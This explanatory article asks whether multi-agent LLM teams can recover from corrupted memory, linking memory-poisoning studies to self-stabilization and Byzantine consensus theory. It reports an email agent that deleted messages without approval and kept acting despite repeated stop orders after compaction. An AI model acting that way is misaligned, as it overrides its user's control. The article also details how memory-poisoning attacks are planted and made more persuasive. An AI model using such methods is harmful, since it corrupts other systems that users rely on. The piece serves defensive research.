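# Can multi-agent AI systems recover after their memory or state is corrupted?

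## Agent teams, their stored state and how it becomes corrupted

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it keeps nothing between calls. A language-model agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly to carry out a task. It performs the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching a database, sending an email or editing a file, and includes the results in the next call. An agent team is a group of agents that exchange messages or share stored text while working on common tasks.

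Because the model keeps nothing, all information about the current job has to be stored as text outside it, in notes, logs, summaries and shared databases. Corrupted state is stored or circulating text that is false, hostile or damaged, whatever the cause, and that can change what agents do. It can keep affecting a team long after its source is gone. Two branches of distributed computing have studied recovery from bad state for decades. Self-stabilization research examines when a system returns to correct behaviour from any starting state, and Byzantine consensus research examines when honest members of a group can agree even though others behave arbitrarily. It is still unclear how much of either applies to agents whose state is ordinary prose, partly because many of the relevant experiments used a single agent rather than a team.

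Suppose a retailer has seven agents handling refunds. One reads customer messages and opens cases, four decide the cases, one issues payments, and one keeps the records and writes a daily summary. All seven read from and write to one data store. The company's written policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. One Monday night, a new entry appears in the data store: "Customers may claim refunds up to 90 days after delivery." The entry is false, and no manager approved it. On Tuesday morning, the four agents that decide cases start using it.

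### Where the state lives

The state closest to the model is the context, the text it receives for one call: instructions, messages, retrieved memories and recent tool results. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, include the server's cache of already processed text, because that cache can affect the output after the text has left the prompt. They use "harness" to mean all the code that runs between model calls. The harness assembles each context, runs the tools, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory, so it can corrupt state even when the model behaves normally.

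During a task, an agent also keeps a scratchpad of notes, such as a plan, a list of open steps or a reminder that a case still lacks a delivery date. Scratchpads are usually lost when the session ends, although the harness may keep a transcript and extract memories from it later.

An agent's private long-term memory persists after a session ends. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides this memory into facts, records of past attempts and their outcomes, and procedures. The procedures form a skill library, a set of reusable instructions or scripts that the agent loads when they seem to fit a task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, rates a poisoned skill as far more dangerous than a poisoned fact, because running a skill has consequences in the world. Some agents revise their own skills after each use.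 Dash and colleagues point out that this process treats every step that ran without an error as validated, even a planted one, and builds later versions of the skill around it.

A shared store is a memory that several agents read from and write to. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes such a store using four properties: who may read an entry, which version is current, where the entry came from, and how it moves between agents. For the sentence about 90 days, this information is missing unless the store records it separately.

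Messages in transit between agents are also state, though short-lived. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which hostile content spread among up to one million agents through paired chats. It also reports that agents with misaligned goals passed those goals on through shared files after experimenters had switched off the memory interface.

Agents also affect the outside world by making payments, sending emails and deleting files. Ding and colleagues separate these effects from internal state because the agent does not fully own them once they have happened, and many cannot be literally undone. The effects can still return as input. For example, a refund paid on day 75 appears in the payment records, where an agent looking for precedents will find one.

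### From one write to many readings

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which entries are written to an agent's long-term memory. A message may include an instruction to remember something. The agent's standing instructions may direct it to save whatever seems important, which leaves the choice to the model. The harness may compress a long conversation and save the summary. The agent may also turn a finished task into a skill. Typically, nothing checks the content between the decision to write and the write.

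The memory system then stores the entry, often rewriting it in the process by extracting short facts, merging similar entries and linking them to others. When a new task arrives, the harness searches for matching entries and copies them into the context. The model produces an answer or an action from that context, where retrieved entries and the real instructions are the same kind of text. The next write to memory draws on the agent's output.

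In the refund team, a deciding agent opens a claim on Tuesday for a parcel that arrived 60 days ago. The harness retrieves the 90-day sentence, and the agent approves the claim and writes a case note citing the 90-day rule. A descendant is a stored entry written using an earlier one, either directly or through other entries, so this note is a descendant of the false entry. By Friday the store holds the original and perhaps a dozen such notes, so deleting the original no longer removes the rule.

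Prompt injection, hostile text in something the agent reads, works only while that text is in the context. A malicious memory write needs to succeed only once, because the harness will fetch the stored content again. Ding and colleagues stress that filtering the current prompt therefore does not repair the damage.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a single agent. The researchers linked tasks from four settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack) into 155 sequences, and each task ran in a separate session with a fresh context. The harness retrieved memories before each session and wrote new ones after it. The researchers added one hostile instruction to one tool result, normally in the first session, and made no further changes, so any later effect had to come through memory. They also excluded retrieved memories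 from the session record used to write new ones, so that the system could not recopy old entries.

The figures below are for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one setting. For the last column, a second model revised the hostile wording over several rounds to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Sequences where the text entered memory | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions where the agent carried it out | Sequences with at least one such session | The same, with revised wording |
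|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 67% |

Hostile text got into memory easily, and the systems differed mostly in what happened afterwards. In one Graphiti run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the hostile text word for word, but the search returned extracted facts that left it out. With the plain wording, the agent acted on the text in only roughly a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it, and in about one in seven with Mem0.

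Later copies of the hostile text appeared in all five systems. With A-MEM, 40% of the sessions that retrieved the text retrieved at least one copy written after the original insertion, and the revised wording raised that share to 63%. In longer sequences that mixed the four settings, the text's effect faded with distance from the insertion for every system but Letta. Filling the memory with harmless content also seems to weaken the effect without reliably removing it. When the researchers first added around 50 harmless conversations, the agent acted on the text in at most about 5% of later sessions, and never with Letta. With Memora, though, the agent still acted on it at least once in 45% of those sequences.

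Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had six agents share one memory store for six rounds, then had a separate model answer questions using only the store. When the store held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, that model repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99% of probes, across four model families. The model had no other source to consult, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a prediction for a refund team that can open the policy document. Li and colleagues also note that an agent restating a retrieved belief adds agreement without adding evidence. In the refund store, for example, the dozen case notes all derive from one sentence, so they are not a dozen separate confirmations.

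### Four causes

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, distinguishes deliberate poisoning from drift through repeated summarising and from facts that have gone out of date. A model's own mistakes can also corrupt memory. Any of these four causes could have produced the 90-day rule.

An outsider can try to corrupt an agent's memory by placing hostile text where the agent will read it and may store it. Dash and colleagues tried six classes of attack on two single-agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. In about half of the attempts, the intended text or a paraphrase of it ended up in memory. Some of the attacks contained only a plausible false fact and no command, so defences that look for suspicious instructions do not cover them. Summarising can also hide hostile material. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM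 Agents* (2026) found that, in multi-agent runs, summaries of toxic conversations passed a toxicity filter but still pushed later agents towards toxic output.

Agents can corrupt their stored state by mistake, without outside interference. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) give the example of an agent that records a graduation in 2015 when the source gave 2012. The wrong date is as relevant, as new and as recent as the right one, so a memory that ranks entries by those qualities cannot distinguish them. Their experiment does not measure how often agents make such mistakes unprompted, because they deliberately planted errors in half of the candidate facts. Errors can also enter when memory is updated. *HaluMem* (2025) sorts these into wrong changes to old information, omission of new information, and conflicting versions.

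Stale facts were true when an agent wrote them down. For example, the retailer may have allowed 90 days over Christmas. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a stored fact was no longer true. The models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question took it for granted, and they struggled to recognize that one change should invalidate related memories. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which memories that only added entries performed worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed.

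Lossy summarising happens because context size is limited. As a session nears the limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked a single agent to suggest deletions in an inbox but take no action until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the count to 13, which suggests that losing the instruction was not the only cause.

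Across their wider tests, the summarisers kept only 17% of such constraints on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), which studied frontier agents on long tasks, found a milder loss, with about a third of the rules gone after the first compaction and two thirds after the tenth. In real user sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore carry on with its task quite competently while losing the constraints it was given.

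A summary can also give a claim more authority than its source did. Shah and Kathrotia describe "authority collapse", in which a memory system merges entries and keeps a claim but drops the limits its source put on it. They report that earlier work observed this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, a record-keeping agent can turn "A customer says support offered 90 days" into "customers may claim refunds up to 90 days after delivery" without inventing anything.

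### Two cases from deployed products

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an assistant agent with access to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told, but it started deleting emails. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that the routine had worked on a small test inbox but that her real one was "too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction to wait. The screenshot shows that she ordered it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, but it kept executing commands, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

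Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a conference speaker who said the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. Yue's own diagnosis is that compaction caused the incident, and the inbox experiment that Wang and colleagues modelled on it makes this plausible.

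Hostile input has also appeared in real use. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant favourable entries in the memories of AI assistants. They came from 31 companies, which were ordinary businesses seeking promotion. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button opened the user's own assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and says their effect varied between products and over time, so the number does not show how many memories changed. Both cases involve single assistants, not teams.

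### Crash, transient and Byzantine faults

Distributed computing sorts failures by how the faulty part behaves. In a crash fault, a component stops permanently. A transient fault is temporary but may leave the state arbitrarily wrong. A standard example is electrical interference that flips bits in memory. After the interference passes, every processor runs its program correctly but on bad data. In a Byzantine fault, a component may do anything, including sending different false messages to different partners. A Byzantine agent is one that may behave this way for as long as the system runs.

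The classical guarantees depend on the type of fault. After a transient fault, self-stabilization ensures convergence (a return to correct behaviour) and closure (staying there while no new fault occurs). Byzantine consensus tolerates agents that keep giving false information, provided they make up a small enough share of the group.

The four causes look little like a crash, because a misinformed agent keeps working. Other agents can notice a crashed agent because it stops responding.

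| Cause | How the 90-day rule could arise | Nearest fault | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | A customer's email presents it as policy and an agent saves it | Transient if the sender writes once; Byzantine if the sender controls an agent | The sender chose the text to persuade |
| Honest model error | An agent misreads the policy document | Transient | The same model may repeat the mistake |
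| Stale fact | A Christmas extension has expired | Transient | No component failed; the world changed |
| Lossy summarising | The daily summary drops "a customer says" | Transient | A new loss can occur at every summary |

The transient label does not fully fit, because classical theory assumes that the fault corrupts only the data and leaves the program intact. Dash and colleagues observe that a language model processes instructions and data as one sequence of text with no structural boundary between them. A false entry can therefore change what the agent does as well as the data it stores. To the rest of the team, a deciding agent that has read the 90-day rule behaves much like a Byzantine agent. It approves bad claims, cites the rule to other agents and writes it back to the store, although it is not trying to deceive and would probably stop if the entry and everything derived from it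 were removed.

The shared store also weakens the assumption that only a few agents will be faulty. If the four agents making a decision all retrieve the same corrupted sentence, it can mislead them all at once.

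## Stating what recovery would mean

Suppose a manager finds the 90-day sentence in the refund team's memory store on Friday and deletes it. The case notes that cite it are still there, the agents may keep approving late claims, and some wrong refunds have already gone out. To say whether the team has recovered, we first have to decide which of these problems must be fixed. Research on self-stabilization also starts by defining recovery, and for simple machines the definition is exact.

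Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, called a system of machines self-stabilizing if it is certain to reach a legitimate state in a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever order the machines move in. He considered machines that can each read only their neighbours' states. If all the machines share a store that records the state of the whole system, a test before each step can keep the system out of bad states. Without such a store, every design he knew of could stay in a bad state forever after one error. The refund team has a shared store, but the corruption is in that store, so a test that relies on its contents gives no protection.

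### Convergence, closure and stabilization time

A system's state consists of every machine's variables and, where machines exchange messages, the messages still in transit. An execution is a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before by a single step. The designer specifies correct behaviour and chooses a set of legitimate states. Convergence means that every execution, from any starting state, reaches a legitimate state in finite time. Closure means that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state, and that the behaviour along the way meets the specification. Current work such as *From State to Link-Register Model* (2026) still uses both conditions and calls the requirement on behaviour "correctness".

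In *Loosely-self-stabilizing Byzantine-tolerant Binary Consensus for Signature-free Message-passing Systems*, Georgiou, Marcoullis and colleagues (2021) divide an execution into two parts, written R = R′ ∘ R_legal. Anything may happen during R′, which is finite, and R_legal meets the specification. A convergence proof shows that R′ always ends, and a closure proof shows that everything after it meets the specification. The recovery period is the length of R′, and stabilization time is the longest recovery period over all starting states and all orders of moves. Researchers count it in moves or in rounds, where a round lasts until every working machine has gone once through its program loop and exchanged messages with the others.

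The definition covers any damage a fault does to the data, provided the program code is intact. It does not need to describe the fault because it applies to "any starting state".

Many well-designed systems have closure without convergence. Paxos, a widely used protocol by which a group of computers agree on a sequence of commands, works correctly when it starts in a proper state. But Blanchard, Dolev and colleagues (2013) point out in *Self-Stabilizing Paxos* that a fault setting a single counter to its maximum value can block the whole group, even though every computer in it still works.

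### Dijkstra's ring

Dijkstra's best-known example solves a practical problem, which is to let exactly one machine at a time use something they all share. The machines stand in a ring, numbered from 0. Each stores one number between 0 and K − 1 and can read the number of the machine on its left. Machine 0 has the last machine on its left. Writing x[i] for the number in machine i, the rules are:

- Machine 0: if x[0] equals the last machine's number, add 1 to x[0], going back to 0 after K − 1.
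- Every other machine i: if x[i] differs from x[i − 1], copy x[i − 1].

A machine whose condition holds has a "privilege", the right to move and to use the shared resource. A scheduler picks one privileged machine at a time, in any order. The legitimate states are those with exactly one privilege.

Take four machines with K = 4 and let a fault leave them in the state (1,3,0,2).

| Move | State afterwards | Machines that may move next |
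|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1,3,0,2) | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 0 | (1,3,0,0) | 1 and 2 |
| Machine 2 copies 3 | (1,3,3,0) | 1 and 3 |
| Machine 1 copies 1 | (1,1,3,0) | 2 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies 3 | (1,1,3,3) | 2 |

From here, the scheduler has only one eligible machine at each step. Machine 2 moves, then machine 3, which gives (1,1,1,1), then machine 0, which gives (2,1,1,1), and the privilege keeps moving round the ring.

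No machine detected the fault. The state (1,1,3,3) is legitimate and (1,1,3,0) is not, but machine 2 reads the same two numbers in both, its own 3 and its neighbour's 1, and does the same thing. The ring recovers because ordinary operation leads back to the legitimate states from any state.

Some machine can always move. If machines 1, 2 and 3 are all stuck, each holds the same number as its left neighbour, so all four numbers are equal and machine 0 can move. A machine that moves loses its privilege, and only the machine on its right reads the changed number, so only that machine can gain one. The count of privileges therefore never rises. Since it also never reaches zero, once there is exactly one privilege there will always be exactly one, which proves closure.

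The first step in proving convergence is to show that machine 0 must keep moving. While it stands still, machine 1 can copy at most once, machine 2 at most twice and machine 3 at most three times, so after at most six moves only machine 0 can move. *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N* (Hoepman, 1999) completes the proof by showing that at some point a number is missing from the ring. Suppose machine 0 has just moved from b to b + 1. It cannot move again until machine 3 also holds b + 1, which machine 3 can get only by copying machine 2. At that moment machines 0, 2 and 3 all hold b + 1, so at least two of the four possible numbers are missing. The other machines only copy, so a missing number stays missing until machine 0 reaches it. Machine 0 then cannot move again until machine 3 holds that number too, and the number can reach machine 3 only through machines 1 and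 2. When it does, all four machines hold the same number and the state is legitimate.

The argument fails if K is too small. *Dijkstra's Self-Stabilizing Algorithm in Unsupportive Environments* (Dolev and Herman, 2001) gives an example with five machines and only three numbers, starting at (0,0,2,1,0). After five moves the ring is at (1,1,0,2,1), the same pattern with every number raised by one modulo 3, and this can repeat forever. The argument also fails if all the machines follow the same rule, as *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973) shows. If four identical machines start at (1,2,1,2) and the scheduler always picks opposite machines one after the other, every second state is symmetrical, so no machine can ever end up as the only one with a privilege.

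Hoepman defines the legitimate set more narrowly than "exactly one privilege". He accepts only states in which the first machines hold some number a and all the rest hold a − 1, or in which all are equal. The traced ring enters that set at (1,1,1,1), after six moves instead of four, so even here the measured recovery time depends on which states the designer counts as legitimate.

### What the guarantee leaves out

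The definition sets no limit on behaviour before convergence. In the state (1,3,0,2), three machines have the privilege at once. If the privilege were the right to pay out refunds, all three could refund the same customer while the ring converged as the theorem predicts. Blanchard and colleagues accept that a self-stabilizing system may lose its safety properties and regain them later. If a fault puts a fake decision in a message channel, they write, "nothing can be done except waiting".

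The numbers in the ring also affect nothing outside it, whereas the refund team pays out money. Convergence would restore a correct store and correct decisions, but it would not reverse a refund paid on day 75. A definition of recovery for the team therefore needs a separate condition for outside effects, for example that someone has found every wrong payment and either reversed it or written it off.

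Faults also have to stop for the guarantee to hold. Blanchard and colleagues say convergence is clearly impossible if transient faults never stop, and Georgiou and colleagues assume that the last one happened before the execution begins. In practice, the guarantee applies between faults, and it is useful if the gaps are longer than the stabilization time. The refund team's gaps may be shorter, because customers write in every day and the record-keeping agent makes a new summary every night. Suppose false entries arrive at random, one every two days on average, and each disappears after three days. The store is then free of false entries only about 22% of the time (e^−1.5).

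A self-stabilizing system must also keep checking indefinitely. Georgiou and colleagues cite the known result that it must keep sending messages even after it finishes its task. If agents close a case and never look at it again, any error in it will remain.

### Weaker guarantees and random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same store and the same customer message can therefore lead to different next states. Always picking the most probable piece removes this randomness, but the model still makes errors. Distributed computing has several weaker forms of stabilization that relax either convergence or closure, and some of them allow for chance.

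Probabilistic self-stabilization relaxes convergence but keeps closure strict. *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) defines convergence here as reaching a legitimate state with probability 1. The paper starts from "weak" stabilization, which requires only that some execution leads to a legitimate state, and proves that a deterministic algorithm with this property can be turned into a probabilistically self-stabilizing one if a random scheduler picks the moves. Every state has a path back to a legitimate state, and random moves eventually follow one.

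An agent team could plausibly meet the convergence half, but it falls short on closure. If each night's clean-up has at least some fixed chance q of restoring a legitimate state, the chance of still being in a bad state after n nights is at most (1 − q)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. But suppose each write has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a harmful falsehood, and the team makes 200 writes a day. It then stays clean for an average of 1,000 writes, or five days, and its chance of a clean month is about 0.25%. With a lower error rate, the team would stay clean longer but still eventually store a harmful falsehood, unless a program blocked the bad writes.

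*Stabilization and pseudo-stabilization* (Burns, Gouda and Miller, 1993) introduced a weaker property called pseudo-stabilization. A stabilizing system reaches a state after which it cannot deviate from its specification, whereas a pseudo-stabilizing system reaches a state after which it does not deviate, even if it still could. In the paper's example, a system in state p may stay there or move to state q, and once in q it can only stay. The specification allows staying in p for ever or staying in q for ever, but not moving from one to the other. Every execution eventually stays in one state for ever, so the system is pseudo-stabilizing. It is not stabilizing, because the forbidden move remains possible while the system is in p. Read literally, the formula R = R′ ∘ R_legal describes only the weaker property, because it covers the execution that happens and not the others that could have happened.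 Dijkstra's definition guarantees the stronger property by requiring the set of legitimate states to be closed.

Burns and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for most practical purposes, partly because an outside observer sees only one execution and so cannot tell the two apart. It does seem to matter for agents with long memories. If no search has retrieved a 90-day entry for a month, the team behaves correctly and its records for that month look the same as those of a team with a clean store, but it could still go wrong at the next late claim. The team with one bad write in a thousand would not achieve pseudo-stabilization either, because it would keep deviating from time to time for as long as it ran.

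Loose self-stabilization relaxes closure instead. *Almost Time-Optimal Loosely-Stabilizing Leader Election on Arbitrary Graphs Without Identifiers* (Kanaya, Eguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition with two numbers. From any state, the expected time to reach a safe state is at most α, and from any safe state, the expected time the system keeps meeting its specification is at least β. The problem is to choose exactly one leader among many simple devices, which no self-stabilizing protocol can do without knowing the exact number of devices. Given only an upper limit N on that number, the paper's protocols converge fairly quickly and then keep a single leader for an expected time of order e^(2N) steps, or roughly 10^43 steps for N = 50.

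The loose form suits a sampling model best, since it requires a short expected recovery and a long expected period of good behaviour but allows occasional failures. However, α and β are hard to find. Kanaya and colleagues derive theirs from the protocol, and Georgiou and colleagues, whose protocol also tolerates Byzantine members, can reduce the chance of a safety violation to the order of 2^−M by choosing a larger M. Drawing several answers from a language model gives no such control unless the errors are independent, and one misleading entry in the context can make all the answers wrong. For an agent team, both numbers have to be measured, and they hold only for the kinds of corruption tested.

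### A legitimate-state test for the refund team

All these definitions assume a set of legitimate states. One line of arithmetic describes that set for the ring, but describing it for the refund team takes a longer list of conditions.

| Condition | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|
| Every entry has a type, a writer, a source and a date | Program |
| Recorded refunds match the payments made; no case has two payments; no refund exceeds the price | Program |
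| Only the payment agent can pay, and only a manager can approve an entry of type "policy" | Program |
| Each refund request came within 30 days of delivery, or has a manager's exception attached | Program, if both dates are separate fields |
| Every statement about policy means the same as the written policy | Judgement |
| Each case note's reason follows from the customer's message and the records | Judgement |
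| Each summary keeps the limits that its source put on a claim | Judgement |
| Every stored fact is still true | Judgement, or a lookup where an official record exists |

A program that compared two dates would have stopped Tuesday's refund for a 60-day-old parcel, whatever the agents had read. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that if a system starts in a state that satisfies its declared rules, every state it can reach also satisfies them, whatever text the model produces, because a program checks the result of each proposed action before accepting it. In Dijkstra's terms, this is closure for the checkable part of the state. The theorem does not show convergence, because it assumes the starting state satisfies the rules and so does not cover a store that already breaks them.

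Permissions can also be checked during recovery. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, limits a copy started from a saved checkpoint to the permissions its source still has. If on Monday the retailer withdrew an agent's permission to make payments, a copy started from Sunday's checkpoint would not have that permission either.

The 90-day sentence can pass every program check on the list, since it has a writer, a source and a date. The rule that only managers approve policy entries would catch it if its type were "policy", but the agent that saved it may have filed it as information about customers. Whether it is a policy statement depends on what it means. Date checks can also require judgment. A program can subtract one date from another, but when half an order arrives on Monday and half on Thursday, someone has to decide which day was the delivery.

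Even a careful judge may miss corruption when reading entries one at a time. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines 614 runs of multi-agent workflows on 32 tasks with three language models, and describes the danger as outside information that looks plausible on its own but distorts later work.

A stored fact can also go stale, as a 90-day Christmas extension would by March. *StateWise* (2026), a study of agents' stored working records, links correctness and safety to whether the records behind an action are still valid in that action's context. A manager's edit to the policy document can take the refund team out of its legitimate set overnight, without any agent making a mistake, whereas the ring's legitimate set never changes, so only a fault can take the ring out of it. Closure for the team therefore needs an extra assumption, either that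 the world doesn't change or that every change reaches the store.

Attempts to extend stability theory to agents stop at about this point. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) model an AI controller together with its memory, its tools and the messages it receives, and derive conditions under which the whole system remains stable. Their equation for messages includes a term for semantic ambiguity, the gap between what someone meant and what the system took in, but they set it to zero and leave it for later work. In the linear version of the model, they also assume that memory fades if left alone, which a sentence stored in a database does not do.

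### What an unreliable judge does to closure

When checking a condition requires judgement, a person or, more often, another language model will do it, and either will sometimes be wrong. Dolev and Herman studied a simple related problem, in which each machine in Dijkstra's ring reads its neighbour's number correctly only with probability p. Any machine may misread at any step, so closure is impossible, and they instead measured the share of time the ring spends in legitimate states.

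Their example is a ring of three machines, each holding 0 or 1. Six of the eight possible states are legitimate, meaning that exactly one machine has a privilege. In the two bad states, (0,1,0) and (1,0,1), all three do. At each step the scheduler picks a machine at random, and that machine reads correctly with probability p. In a legitimate state, only one of the three machines can move the ring into a bad state by misreading, so this happens with probability (1 − p)/3. From a bad state, the ring returns to a legitimate one with probability p. In the long run, it spends a share (1 − p)/(1 + 2p) of its time in bad states. That share is 10% when p is 3/4 and 25% when p is 1/2, the same as if the ring moved at random among the eight states.

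If a model reviewing the refund store misses a false entry, convergence takes longer. If it marks a true entry as false and the team deletes it, the repair takes a correct store out of its legitimate state. Suppose the store holds 300 true entries, and the model reviews them all every night, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly marking each one as false. If the team deletes every marked entry, the chance that the store loses none of them in a night is 0.99^300, or about 5%. On average, a review of all 300 removes three true entries, and one of them may be the 30-day rule.

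Errors are probably not independent, since the same model tends to misread the same sentence in the same way. In that case, the losses come mostly in the first few nights and then stop. The store stabilizes around whatever the judge accepts, which may not be what the company would accept.

### Agreement, correct answers and intended behaviour

In consensus research, a protocol can succeed even if the agents agree on a false value. The definition that Georgiou and colleagues use requires that all non-faulty members decide, that they decide on the same value, and that a non-faulty member proposed that value. Suppose all four deciding agents have read the false entry, and each follows its program and proposes 90 days. If they all then decide on 90 days, the protocol has met all three conditions, because agents that follow their program count as non-faulty.

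Some work on language-model teams defines the goal similarly. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025), each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 1, and consensus means that all the agents approach a common number over time. No number is correct, so the set-up can measure agreement but not error. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, by Lee, Yun and colleagues, instead starts from the concern that unreliable agents may sway their neighbours towards incorrect conclusions, which would make the agents less accurate even as they agree more.

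Agents can also give the same answer while differing internally. *Graph-Theoretic Agreement for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that a model's output does not always reveal its internal state, particularly when the model has hidden instructions. Two refund agents with different standing instructions may both write "30 days" and still decide the next unusual claim differently.

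Correct answers are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because an agent can give them while still relying on the false entry. For example, a claim made on day 20 is valid under both the 30-day and 90-day rules. If every claim in a week is made within 30 days, the team can score 100% with its store fully corrupted.

Intended behaviour can also differ from the written policy, which may not cover everything the company wants. Suppose the company wants to refund a dangerous product whenever a customer reports it, but the policy doesn't say so. A team that refuses such a claim on day 40 is internally consistent and applies the policy correctly, but the company would still call the decision wrong. Repairing the memory store wouldn't fix this, because the policy itself is incomplete.

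Dijkstra's ring avoids these problems because its numbers don't represent anything outside the ring. Only the relations between them matter, so the states (1,1,1,1) and (2,2,2,2) are equally legitimate. A refund store in which every note gives 90 days is likewise as consistent as one in which every note gives 30, and agents that repair the store by comparing its entries would leave either one unchanged. But only the company's written policy determines which one is correct, so any definition of a legitimate state for the team has to refer to that document.

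## Keeping a source that corruption cannot reach

The company's written policy is the standard for judging whether the refund team has recovered, so it has to stay correct after the shared store is corrupted, and the agents have to be able to read it. Every recovery method depends on a trusted base, the part of the system that the method assumes is free of corruption. In classical self-stabilization, the trusted base is the program code.

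### The assumption that code stays intact

*Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (Duvignau, Raynal and Schiller, 2022) assumes that a transient fault can change anything in a system's state, including the program counter (the register that holds the address of the next instruction), but never the program code. These faults include temporary violations of the design assumptions, such as a period in which too many machines are Byzantine. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine- and Intrusion-tolerant Consensus* (2021), by the same three researchers, makes the same exception for code. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016) states that a self-stabilizing algorithm can handle any corruption of random-access memory (RAM), which a machine rewrites as it works, but not of read-only memory (ROM).

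A small change to Dijkstra's ring shows why the exception is necessary. Suppose a fault can overwrite each machine's rule as well as its number. A fault leaves the ring at (1,3,0,2), as before, and also changes machine 2's rule to "never move". Machine 3 copies 0 from machine 2, machine 1 copies 1 from machine 0, and the ring reaches (1,1,0,0). A healthy ring also passes through this state, but only machine 2 can move next, so this ring stops permanently. The convergence proof relied on every machine following its rule in every state, which a fault can now prevent.

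### Reinstalling code from a protected copy

Most computers run their programs from rewritable memory, so making the assumption hold takes some engineering. Dolev and Yagel (2008), in *Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems*, built prototypes on an Intel Pentium processor using three approaches. The first periodically reinstalls the whole operating system and restarts it. The second reinstalls only the executable part and checks conditions on the variables, matching the theory's division between code and state. The third uses a very small operating system designed from the start to be self-stabilizing.

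Reinstallation helps only if the fault cannot alter the clean copy or prevent the reinstallation. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes a substation control application at ENEL, Italy's main electricity supplier. Electromagnetic interference in the substations flips bits in memory, so a periodic signal from outside the processor resets it and makes it reload the program from an EPROM, a chip the running program cannot rewrite.

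A patent application by Dolev and Haviv (2008), *Apparatus and Methods for Stabilization of Processors, Operating Systems and Other Hardware*, describes a small circuit outside the processor that counts down from a set value. The operating system can request a reset at a convenient moment, but if the count reaches zero or holds an impossible value, the circuit resets the processor anyway. The reset does not clear main memory, so a restoration program then checks the state that the operating system saved there. Shortening the countdown speeds up recovery but slows normal work.

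The same application describes a way to protect fixed settings. The designer marks the memory addresses that hold them. After the operator sets the system up and turns a switch, the hardware burns those values into ROM, then serves every read of those addresses from the ROM copy and ignores all writes to them. *Stabilization enabling technology* (2012), by the same two researchers, explains that the designer then needs a recovery argument only for the parts of the state that change. In the refund team, the 30-day limit would be a fixed setting, but the case notes would still need a recovery argument because they change.

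This protection comes in layers. In *Self-stabilizing autonomic recoverer for eventual Byzantine software*, one program monitors and restarts the others, and a process inside the operating system's kernel keeps that program running. *Self-Stabilization as a Foundation for Autonomic Computing* (Brukman, Dolev and colleagues, 2007) combines a self-stabilizing processor, operating system, compiler and recovery program. Each layer reduces what the designer has to assume, but the lowest one still depends on an assumption. *Self-stabilizing Host Systems* (Dolev and Yagel, 2007) therefore includes the secure start-up of a minimal trusted computing base among its main design ideas.

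Read-only code can still fail if the processor reads it wrongly. Boelmann, Weis and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Stabilizing Micro Controller for Large-Scale Sensor Networks*, examined a small processor with its program in ROM. Its instructions contain operation codes and data, such as numbers and addresses. If a bit error moves the program counter into one of the data fields, the processor treats the number there as an operation, even though the program itself is unchanged. In the worst case, it loops over such numbers forever, and one of them happens to reset the watchdog timer, which would otherwise restart the machine. All three of their remedies require hardware that blocks execution of anything stored in RAM. One of them also adds a circuit that accepts a timer reset from only one address in the program.

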